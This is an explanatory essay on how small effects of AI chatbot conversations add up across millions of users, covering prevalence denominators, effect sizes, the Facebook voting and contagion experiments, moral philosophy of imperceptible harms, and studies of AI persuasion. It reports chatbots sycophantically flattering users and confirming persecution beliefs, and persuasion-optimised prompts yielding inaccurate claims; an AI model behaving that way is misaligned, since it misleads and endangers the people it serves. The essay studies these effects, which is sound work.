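# How small effects of AI conversations add up across millions of users

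## From one conversation to a population: the quantities involved

ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, has more than a billion users a week. At that scale, a chatbot can change a population by affecting many people slightly or a few people severely. Suppose many people ask it whether their city should cap rents, and its answers lean slightly to one side. Each reader moves a little in that direction, too little for anyone to notice. Now suppose one user in fifty thousand, who has hardly slept for a week and believes his neighbours are watching him, reads a reply that confirms his belief and ends up in hospital, while the other 49,999 come to no harm.

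The rent answers matter because so many people read them. The hospital case matters for the same reason, since one in 50,000 people is 20,000 people out of a billion. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to find.

### Effects, and what to compare them with

The *per-conversation effect* is the average change in a belief, feeling or action that one conversation causes, compared with what would have happened without it. If readers of the rent answer rate their support for a cap at 51 out of 100 on average, and would otherwise have rated it at 50.5, the effect is half a point. The *population effect* is the total or average change across everyone who uses the system, including changes in the people they influence, such as a friend who hears the argument from them.

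Any claim about either effect needs a *counterfactual*, meaning what the same people would have believed, done or suffered without the AI system. For much ordinary use, the alternative is a page of search results. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a usage study written largely at OpenAI, describes information-seeking on ChatGPT as a very close substitute for web search. Suppose a conversation moves readers half a point, and search results would have moved them just as far in the same direction. An experiment that compares people who talked to a chatbot with people who read nothing would measure the half point, but not the chatbot's effect relative to a world without it, which is almost zero.

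The same problem is clearer in the case of the man in hospital, because he might have ended up there anyway. In any large group, some people are in crisis in a given week, whatever software they use. *Prevalence* is the share of users, conversations or messages that an observer counts as showing some sign in a given period, whatever caused it. The prevalence of distress among users can be high whether a chatbot makes distress worse, relieves it, or does neither.

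People also differ in *susceptibility*, which is how strongly a given person, in a given state, responds to a given output. The sleepless man, for example, might have been unaffected by the same reply a month earlier. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research on adolescents in which heavier social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. These associations do not establish a causal effect, as the paper notes, but they are a reason to look at individuals as well as the average.

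### Users, conversations and messages

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to an OpenAI press briefing reported in Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that OpenAI passed one billion in August and cited 1.2 billion in late September. These are all OpenAI's own counts. Google reports a billion users for its Gemini app and Meta reports more than a billion for Meta AI, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, but those figures are monthly, so they include people who open the app only once a month and would be missing from most weekly counts.

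The number of weekly users is a poor measure of how much people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a person as active after one message in seven days, so someone who asked for a single recipe counts the same as someone who talks to the system every night. The number of messages is a better measure of volume. Chatterji and colleagues put the total at 18 billion a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 per user. At that average, 1.2 billion people would send roughly 31 billion messages a week. The average has probably changed since then, though. In OpenAI's sample of accounts opened since October 2025, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, but rapid growth has also brought in many new users.

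The conversation is a unit between the user and the message. Chatterji and colleagues define it as a series of messages between a user and the chatbot. It can be two lines long or last for weeks.

The same facts can give rates that differ by a large factor, depending on which of these three denominators is used. Suppose an imaginary service has a million users in a week, and each user has ten conversations of five messages. A thousand of the users each have one conversation that shows signs of a crisis, and the signs appear in two messages of each of those conversations.

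| Denominator | Cases | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 10 million | 0.01% |
| Messages | 2,000 | 50 million | 0.004% |

A company could truthfully publish any of the three rates, and the largest is 25 times the smallest.

Real figures show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. If the average user was still sending about 26 messages a week, an affected user sent about four that showed such signs, although the rounding in the published rates allows anything from about two to six. These users' other messages were presumably about ordinary topics, which makes the rate per message lower than the rate per user.

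This makes comparisons between companies easy to get wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and their co-authors, reports a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. That figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI's rate is the share of users whose messages show signs of illness, while the Claude rate is the share of conversations that might seriously distort a user's beliefs.

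The length of the period matters too. Suppose 0.1% of users show signs of crisis in a given week. The yearly figure is also 0.1% if they are the same people all year, but 5.2% if they are different people every week. The weekly rate alone is not enough to show which is closer to the truth, and the two cases would call for very different responses.

Harm to people is usually best measured per user over a stated period, since a person is what gets hurt. Tests are more naturally measured per conversation or per message, because testers can generate those. Much of the difficulty in making claims about safety comes from having evidence about conversations or messages and needing a conclusion about users.

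### The basic sum

A first estimate of a population effect is a multiplication:

*population effect ≈ people reached × conversations each × average effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts*

Suppose 50 million people each have four conversations with an AI about rents before a referendum on a rent cap. Each conversation raises a person's chance of voting for the cap by 0.1 percentage points, and a quarter of that effect lasts until polling day. This produces 50,000,000 × 4 × 0.001 × 0.25 = 50,000 extra votes for the cap. The average person is 0.1 percentage points more likely to vote for it, and nobody could tell which votes were the extra ones.

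Each factor is easy to get wrong. The number of people reached includes only those who have the relevant kind of conversation, often a small part of the user base. Chatterji and colleagues classify only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection. But ChatGPT was handling about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so that share is about 50 million messages a day.

Multiplying the average effect per conversation by the average number of conversations gives the wrong total if heavy users respond differently from light users. For example, half of all users might have one conversation each, with an effect of 1 point, while the other half have nine each, with an effect of 3 points per conversation. An experiment that recruits users at random and gives each of them a single conversation would find an average effect of 2 points. Multiplying that by the average of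 five conversations gives 10 points per user, but the true figure is 14, because the people who talk most also respond most strongly. If heavy users were less responsive than light ones, the estimate would be too high. The effect therefore has to be averaged over conversations as they actually occur, which a study that counts every participant equally does not do.

The sum also assumes that effects add, which they may not. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated distortions compound, because a person who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances that the belief helped to create. This is plausible, but their data come from single transcripts, so they could not follow anyone for long enough to check. Li and colleagues observe that repetition can make an answer more credible, but also that a later reply can correct an earlier mistake. A tenth conversation about rents may well have less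 effect than the first because the reader already knows the arguments. The multiplication also leaves out knock-on effects on people the user talks to, such as a friend at dinner, which need a separate term.

I would use the result to estimate the size of a problem to within a factor of ten or so, and to see which input most needs measuring, rather than as a forecast.

### A small shift in most users, a severe outcome in a few

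The multiplication can give the same total for very different situations. Fifty thousand extra votes could come from a slight nudge to 50 million people or from a complete change of mind in 50,000, and the referendum count would be the same. With harm, it matters how the total is spread across people. A slightly worse mood for a million people and a suicide are different kinds of harm, and there is no obvious way to compare their sizes.

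Averages are a poor guide to severe cases. If one user in 50,000 falls by 80 points on a 100-point well-being scale, the average drops by 0.0016 points, which no study could detect. If everyone else improved by 0.01 points, the average would rise, and a trial with enough participants would correctly show that the chatbot improved average well-being, without revealing the severe declines.

So the two problems call for different evidence. For a shift that most users share, researchers need to establish how large it is, whether it lasts, and whether different users are pushed in the same direction or in directions that cancel out. For a severe outcome in a few users, they need to identify those users, learn what made them susceptible, and estimate how many would have been seriously harmed even without the system.

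Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users and flatter them more than the facts warrant. This habit can have both small and severe effects. In most conversations, it might leave a person a little surer of what they already thought. But Sharma and colleagues found that sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism in conversations with a marked potential to distort someone's view of reality. In some of these, the model confirmed elaborate stories of persecution.

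### Why checking outputs one at a time can miss both

A common way to test a chatbot is to send it prompts and grade each reply against a set of rules. This works well when the text itself is the problem, as with instructions for making a weapon. It works much less well for the rent answers, because each one might be accurate, civil and within the range of what a fair-minded person could write. The lean appears only when someone compares thousands of them, and even that comparison doesn't measure the effect on readers.

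The same difficulty arises within one person's history. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. In each reply, the assistant acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible reading of events, and each reply would pass review. Over many sessions the assistant keeps validating the same account, and other explanations may become harder for the user to consider. Li and colleagues argue that finding no unacceptable reply in a sample does not show that months of use are safe. They also argue that repetition alone is not evidence of harm, and they cite studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions.

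A reply that risks a severe outcome may look harmless to anyone who hasn't read what came before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary request can mean something else after signs of distress, which may have appeared in a separate conversation. The company now has a model write short notes about such signs, which ChatGPT can consult later. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, the new measures improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting level, so the share of responses that remain unsafe is unknown.

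Reading the entire transcript helps, but the harm usually happens outside the conversation. A user may act on bad advice and never come back to mention it. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly rate a conversation's potential for harm, and they regard their counts of harm that visibly occurred as a likely lower bound.

A sample can also miss rare events. If one conversation in fifty thousand goes badly wrong, a random sample of ten thousand has about an 80% chance of containing no such conversation. Finding none would also be compatible with a considerably higher rate.

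This affects what a developer can claim in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Graded outputs can support one step of that argument, which is how often the model writes something it should not. A claim about effects on people also needs evidence on how much the outputs influence readers, how many users resemble the sleepless man, and what would have happened to them without the chatbot.

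## Why an effect too small to notice in one person can matter in a population

The half-point shift from the rent answers is negligible by the usual measures of effect size. Those measures compare an effect with the existing differences between people, and people's views on rents differ by far more than half a point. The comparison is useful for predicting how one reader will vote, but much less useful for estimating how many votes will change.

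### Standard measures of effect size

The *standardised mean difference*, also called Cohen's *d*, lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. It is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically lie from the average. If support for a rent cap has a standard deviation of 25 points, a half-point difference between the groups' averages gives a *d* of 0.5 ÷ 25 = 0.02.

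The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two variables follow a linear relation, from 0 for none to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. Researchers often square it and call the result the *variance explained*, meaning the share of an outcome's variance (the standard deviation squared) that goes with the supposed cause. In an experiment with two equal groups and a small effect, *r* is about half of *d*. The rent answers therefore have an *r* of 0.01 and explain 0.01% of the variance in opinion, which sounds negligible.

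The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling an *r* of .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that these labels are meaningless without a comparison, and report that Cohen came to regret them. They think squaring *r* is even worse. In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and wins the value of each coin that lands heads. The dime is worth twice as much as the nickel, and its correlation with the winnings (0.89) is twice the nickel's (0.45). But after squaring, the dime explains 80% of the variance and the nickel 20%, which makes the dime seem four times as important.

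Variance explained is especially misleading for rare yes-or-no outcomes. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a statistics tutorial, describes a trial in which aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack roughly in half but explained only 0.11% of the variance. Most people in such a trial have no heart attack with or without aspirin, so knowing whether someone took it barely helps predict whether they will have one. Aspirin still greatly benefited the people whose heart attacks it prevented.

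### Batting averages

The psychologist Robert Abelson came across the same problem while arguing with a colleague about luck in sport. Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, asked how much of the variance in a single baseball at-bat comes from differences in skill between major-league players. A player's batting average is the share of official at-bats in which he gets a hit. Abelson took the mean of players' true averages to be .270 and the standard deviation to be .025. Since a hit counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the total variance is 0.27 × 0.73, and the calculation is short:

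*variance explained by skill = 0.025² ÷ (0.27 × 0.73) ≈ 0.003*

Batting skill explains about a third of 1% of the variance in whether a baseball player gets a hit in a single at-bat. Abelson asked staff and graduate students in Yale's psychology department to estimate this figure. All of them knew the concept of explained variance, but the median of their 61 answers was 25%, and only one person guessed too low. Even when a very good batter (.320) is compared with a poor one (.220), skill explains just 1.3% of the variance, although the good batter gets about 45% more hits.

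Teams nevertheless pay a lot for good batters, because a player has many at-bats in a season, typically about 550 according to Funder and Ozer. If each at-bat is independent, Abelson's figures imply that skill explains about 64% of the variance in players' averages over that many at-bats. A skilled batter's advantage doesn't grow over the season, but it is present in every at-bat, while good and bad luck largely offset each other.

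The same thing happens across people. In the invented referendum on rents, knowing about the effect that added 50,000 votes barely helps predict what any one of the 50 million people will do. But if each person were otherwise equally likely to vote for or against, and they all decided independently, chance would typically move the total by only about 3,500 votes, far less than the effect does. Real voters respond to the same news, so the total is much less predictable than this, but the effect still adds 50,000 votes.

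In an unpublished 1986 reply to Abelson, the biostatistician James Hanley argued that the paradox should surprise nobody who understands yes-or-no outcomes, which are hard to predict even for someone who knows the exact probability. He also suspected that the wording of the question had pushed up the guesses. Neither point changes the arithmetic, and the first also applies to the effects of chatbots, since a vote or a hospital admission is a yes-or-no outcome.

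### Whether small effects add up

Abelson thought tiny effects deserve attention when they can accumulate, and he gave advertising and education as examples. Funder and Ozer extend the argument to most of psychology. They imagine a political consultant choosing between two television adverts that 30 million people will see, whose effectiveness differed by *r* = .05 in experiments. If viewers split about evenly on the outcome, that correlation amounts to five percentage points, or 1.5 million people. They also imagine an agreeable new college student who has 20 social encounters a day. She has 550 encounters in less than a month, so even a slight advantage in each could soon make her noticeably more popular.

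The advert's effect adds up across many people who each respond once, so the total requires only that viewers at home respond as the participants in the experiment did. The student's popularity depends on many encounters having a lasting effect on how others see her. This is a stronger assumption, and Funder and Ozer accept that it often fails. For example, people get used to a repeated stimulus, and moods tend to return to their usual level.

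Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, worry that psychologists have gone from dismissing all small effects to accepting them all as important. They looked at 48 papers that cited a 2021 article defending small effects, by Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow. 31 used it to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered why the effect might not matter. Primbs and colleagues (2022) similarly warn that the 2021 article could become a blanket justification for any small effect.

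Anvari and colleagues want researchers to distinguish the effect observed in a study from the effect expected in the setting they care about. They say that anyone who claims an effect will grow should name the mechanism, explain why opposing mechanisms won't cancel it, and make the claim testable. In one of their examples, a Facebook field experiment, a message to users also affected their close friends, which made the total effect larger. But in another, American officials extended marriage programmes based on research with middle-class couples to poorer couples, and the results were positive at one site, null at six and negative at another.

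This demand seems fair to me, and it also applies to reassuring claims. A developer who says that a half-point shift will fade, or that users will learn to discount a slant in the answers, is making a prediction that needs evidence.

Small effects are also hard to measure. Funder and Ozer calculate that an experiment needs about 1,500 participants to distinguish an observed *r* of .05 from zero at the usual 95% level. By the same method, a *d* of 0.05 needs about 6,000 participants and a *d* of 0.02 needs more than 38,000. Even a sample that large doesn't correct flaws in the study's design. If participants guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers slightly, that alone could produce a shift of half a point.

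### How many people a small shift moves across a line

Many decisions turn a matter of degree into a yes or a no. A voter who only slightly favours a rent cap casts the same yes vote as one who strongly favours it. Suppose opinions on the cap follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and people vote yes if their opinion is above the midpoint, so half of them vote yes. If everyone's opinion then moves up by 0.05 standard deviations, the people who were less than that far below the midpoint switch to yes.

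The standard bell curve is about 0.4 high at its centre, so the share of people who cross is roughly 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, or two percentage points. The vote goes from 50–50 to 52–48. Among 50 million voters, a million people have changed sides, and yes leads by two million votes.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Variance explained | Share who cross the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
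| 0.05 | 0.06% | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% | 19.1% |

The shift that moves a million voters explains about one part in 1,600 of the variance in opinion. Most voters stay on the side where they started, and even those who switch sides have changed their opinions only slightly.

The result depends on how many people are close to the threshold. If an action requires stronger support, such as an opinion one standard deviation above the average, the same shift raises the share who act from 15.9% to 17.1%, a gain of 1.2 points. The effect is smaller still when opinion is polarised. Suppose voters form two equal camps, centred 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint, and the overall standard deviation stays the same. A shift of 0.05 then moves about 0.5% of people across the midpoint, because few people are near it.

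The calculation also assumes that everybody moves by the same amount. If only committed supporters became more enthusiastic, the average could rise by 0.05 standard deviations without changing any votes. If the shift came mainly from undecided voters, far more than 2% might change their votes. Funder and Ozer cite a similar observation by the statistician Andrew Gelman that a programme that raised school grades by 0.1 points on average could have raised a tenth of the students' grades by a full point and the rest not at all.

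An experimenter who cares about votes should therefore measure votes where possible, instead of working them out from a shift on an opinion scale.

### The Facebook voting message

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook randomly assigned every adult user in the United States who opened the site to one of three groups (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*). About 60 million people saw a reminder to vote with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. About 611,000 saw the same reminder without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message.

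The researchers then matched 6.3 million of these users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than among people who saw no message. The reminder without faces had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message with faces led about 60,000 people who saw it to vote, along with about 280,000 close friends of people who saw it. The total of 340,000 was about 0.14% of the voting-age population.

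The experiment was very large, but its estimate of the direct effect is imprecise. The researchers could match only about one user in ten to a voting record, which left roughly 60,000 matched users in the group that saw no message. The standard error of 0.17 points gives a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.72 points. Scaled up using the researchers' method, that is about 9,000 to 114,000 direct votes. The true number could be higher, because the method assumes no effect on users whose records could not be matched.

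The estimate for friends is larger and depends on more assumptions. Bond and colleagues estimated that each close friend who saw the message raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. They defined close friends by how often two people interacted on the site, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. About 98% of users saw the message with faces, so almost everyone in the comparison group had friends who had seen it, and the experiment could not show what turnout would have been if Facebook had posted nothing.

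Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election with about 15 million matched users (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). The unadjusted comparison showed a turnout increase of 0.17 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.40), so chance could explain it. When the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimate was 0.24 points (0.03 to 0.44). They estimated a total of 270,000 extra voters, two-thirds of them friends of people who saw the message.

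Both results point to higher turnout, and adjusting for past voting is a normal way to gain precision. But several of the same researchers worked on both studies, and both intervals come close to zero. It is reasonable to believe that the messages increased turnout slightly, but the estimates of 340,000 and 270,000 extra votes are much less reliable.

Extra turnout does not necessarily change who wins. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But the Facebook message did not favour a party, so the votes it added would have partly cancelled each other out. A message with the same effect on each person could have changed the margin much more if it had been shown mainly to one side's supporters.

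### The emotional contagion study

Facebook's other well-known experiment ran for a week in January 2012 and covered 689,003 people (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). Facebook hid some of the friends' posts that contained positive words from one group of users, and some that contained negative words from another. For the comparison groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

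When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words they used fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand (*d* = 0.02), and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points (*d* = 0.001). Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects, of about the same size. Kramer and colleagues argued that the results still mattered because of Facebook's scale. They wrote that even a *d* of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013, and suggested that this was important for public health.

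Public criticism focused on consent, because users had accepted Facebook's general terms but nobody had asked them about this experiment. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in an *Editorial Expression of Concern* that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. He was still concerned that the company may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

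The objections to the measurements matter more for the argument about scale. Pew Research Center summed up the findings as "not much, actually". Galen Panger, a researcher at Berkeley, argued that the design was too poor to settle whether Facebook affects well-being. One problem is that hiding positive posts raises the share of negative ones. About 47% of posts contained positive words and 22% contained negative ones. If no post contained both, hiding half of the positive posts would raise the negative share from 22% to 29%, so users might have been responding to the higher share of negative posts rather than the loss of positive ones. They might also have matched their friends' tone without feeling any different.

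Later evidence makes it doubtful that the word counts measured feelings at all. In four studies, reported in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window...*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) asked young adults how they felt throughout the day. Their answers neither predicted nor were predicted by the emotion words they used on Facebook. Human judges who read the posts identified how people felt much better than the word counts did.

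The multiplication by Kramer and colleagues may be correct for words and still be almost no evidence about health. A small effect on the right outcome is important when it reaches many people, but including more people doesn't make a poor measure of mood more accurate.

### What has to be true for the total to matter

The voting message is a good example of small effects adding up because most of the conditions were easy to meet. It reached 60 million people and pushed them all towards voting. Its effect had to last only until the polls closed that evening, and each extra vote could be counted.

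The same conditions are harder to meet when a chatbot influences opinion. If it pushes some users towards supporting a rent cap and others towards opposing it, the average shift can be zero even when many people have changed their minds. An opinion formed in a conversation in March must last until November to affect a referendum held then. The chatbot must also reach people who would not have read the same arguments elsewhere.

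The outcome must also be sensitive to small changes. A two-point shift can change the result of a close referendum but not of a landslide. Other outcomes don't depend on crossing a threshold. If a slightly more cautious answer about a symptom leads one more person in 100,000 to see a doctor in time, that person benefits whether or not anyone else does.

### Whether imperceptible effects count morally

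The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people can act wrongly when their combined effect is large, even if no individual can notice the difference. He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim attached to a machine. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. Then the torturers change their routine, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but now no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

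Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that the torturers had stopped doing wrong. One explanation is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Another is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny chances when an act affects a very large number of people or when people take the same chance very many times, and both conditions apply to a chatbot with a billion users.

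Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), offered a more direct answer based on expected value, which is the size of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a new order. A customer who doesn't know which purchase will be the trigger should expect to cause the production of 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, the same as if each purchase caused one more chicken to be produced.

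Kagan thought the torturers' case must also contain such triggers. A victim who feels fine at the start and terrible at the end must at some point change his answer when asked whether he feels worse than he did at first. Kagan argued that the turn of the switch that changes his answer makes a perceptible difference.

Julia Nefsky disputes this in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). "In pain" may be vague in the same way as "heap". A thousand grains of sand can make a heap although no particular grain turned a non-heap into one. The victim must change his answer at some turn, but this doesn't prove that he feels any different than he did one turn earlier. If she is right, expected value can't explain what is wrong with each torturer's act, because there may be no single turn that triggers the harm.

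In a 2019 paper on the expected-consequences response, Mark Budolfson raises an objection that applies even where triggers exist. Kagan's calculation works if every purchase is equally likely to be the trigger. But real supply chains have slack, since shops throw away unsold stock and suppliers ignore small changes in demand. A customer may have good reason to think the chance of making a difference is far below one in 25. If so, the expected effect of a purchase is well below the average effect.

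In the referendum, if the 50,000 people who vote for the cap because of the chatbot would otherwise have voted against it, the chatbot moves the margin by 100,000 votes. If every result between a two-million-vote defeat and a two-million-vote victory was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the chatbot changes the outcome is 100,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 2.5%. If reliable polls instead put the cap a million votes behind, the chance is close to zero.

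Nefsky and Budolfson are mainly concerned with people who each control one small act, such as a purchase, but a developer's decision about how to train a model affects every conversation the model has. The developer is more like the torturer under the old routine, who turned the switch a thousand times on one victim and could hardly excuse himself by saying that no single turn hurt. The developer is responsible for the combined effect, so saying that each conversation makes no noticeable difference is a weak defence.

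Budolfson's point about slack still applies to the whole shift, as the landslide shows. The victims in Parfit's example end up in agony because the tiny increases in pain all happen to the same people. But if a chatbot lowered a billion people's mood by a hundredth of a point on a 100-point scale, and nobody's by more, no one would be in agony. Whether those losses are serious in total depends on whether tiny losses to different people can be added together, and philosophers disagree about that. The case for concern is much stronger when the small effects build up in one person, push some people across a threshold that matters to them, or combine to decide something that affects everyone, such as an election.

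## How far a conversation moves people, and how much of that lasts

The half-point shift from the rent answers is invented. When researchers tell a chatbot to persuade people and then measure their opinions, they often find shifts of around 10 points on a 100-point scale. But most of these experiments paid people to have the conversation and took their main measurement as soon as it ended. Ordinary chatbot use could have a far smaller effect when measured months later.

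### AI against expert human persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated the statement again. A program matched each of them at random with an AI model or a human, without telling them which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

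The researchers compared every persuader with an *active control*, a conversation with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The control group also chatted with an AI and rated the statement twice, so neither of those can explain the effect.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
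| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and earned more when they persuaded more. AI's effect was still 4.6 points larger than theirs, or about 12.9 points.

Then 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Compared only with the AI conversations from the same experiment, they trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 afterwards. Their own improvement of 1.0 point could be due to chance.

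The lead seems to come from how much text an AI can produce. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the AI had to send replies of about 55 words after a wait of about 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Longer replies contain more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variance in persuasive effect. These are group averages, so the figure doesn't measure how well claims predict any one person's response. The number of accurate claims explained less of the variance (75%), and participants were poor at noticing a persuader's false claims.

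The role of claims is less certain than the role of text output as a whole, because the experiment changed length and speed together and didn't randomise the number of claims. The chat's rules may also have held the humans back, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for an answer.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI, with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, or, in the control group, with a chatbot about something unrelated. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, about three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence, although the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Part of an unexpected pound is also easy to give away, and larger gifts may be harder to influence.

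### What changes the size of the effect

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), an earlier paper from the same group, gives a better idea of what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. It covers 19 models and 707 political issues, with 76,977 responses from UK adults.

Training affected persuasiveness more than model size did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the estimated gain from using a hundred times as much computing power to train a model. A developer can therefore make a chatbot noticeably more persuasive with an update meant for some other purpose. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points.

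The prompt also affected how persuasive a model was. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. But with the second prompt, only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

It is less clear how much the conversation itself adds. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, which implies that conversation moved people about 10 points and the message about 7. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive exchanges were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 participants that reading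 AI-written messages was enough to change people's views, even on policies as contested as an assault weapons ban.

Views about candidates may be harder to move. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for one candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release about the paper, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that when the chatbot supported the candidate a participant opposed, Americans moved by about two to four points on average, and Canadians and Poles by roughly 10. Few participants changed how they planned to vote. Americans had probably made up their minds about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris long before the experiment.

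### Chatbots and campaign adverts

Political campaigns already have other ways to persuade people, so it is useful to compare chatbots with those. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 participants in total. In the first, some people talked to a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy, and a third group watched an unrelated video.

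On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved people by 0.363 points immediately and 0.206 points after five weeks. The teacher's video moved them almost as much, by 0.349 and 0.196 points. It made no difference whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or an AI. A second experiment compared a newer model with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and again the chatbot was no more persuasive.

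This result may differ from AI's victory over champion debaters because the chatbots behaved very differently. Chen and colleagues told theirs to build rapport and listen actively, and it wrote a median of 258 words in an entire conversation. The AI that beat the debaters averaged more than that per reply. If the amount of text explains that AI's lead, a chatbot this brief probably wouldn't have one.

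Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of winning a vote. They priced YouTube adverts at $50 per thousand views, or five cents each. The video had a lasting effect of about five percentage points in the experiment, but viewers at home pay less attention, so the researchers assumed the effect there would be only 1% as large. That means one extra supporter per 2,000 views, at a cost of $100. They recruited people to talk to the chatbot through adverts on Meta's platforms and payments to survey participants, which cost between $2.39 and $3.68 per conversation. With a five-point effect, one conversation in 20 produces an extra supporter, so each supporter costs between $48 and $74.

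The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues discounted the video's effect by 99% and the chatbot's not at all. With the same discount, the chatbot would cost $4,800 to $7,400 per supporter. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. Someone who chooses to type replies is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for an advert to end, so the chatbot may deserve a smaller discount. But to match the video's cost per supporter, it would have to keep at least 48 times as large a share of its effect.

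### Effects where nobody set out to persuade

Most people who use a chatbot are not talking to one that has been instructed to change their minds. They may just want a quick answer, some advice or help with a letter.

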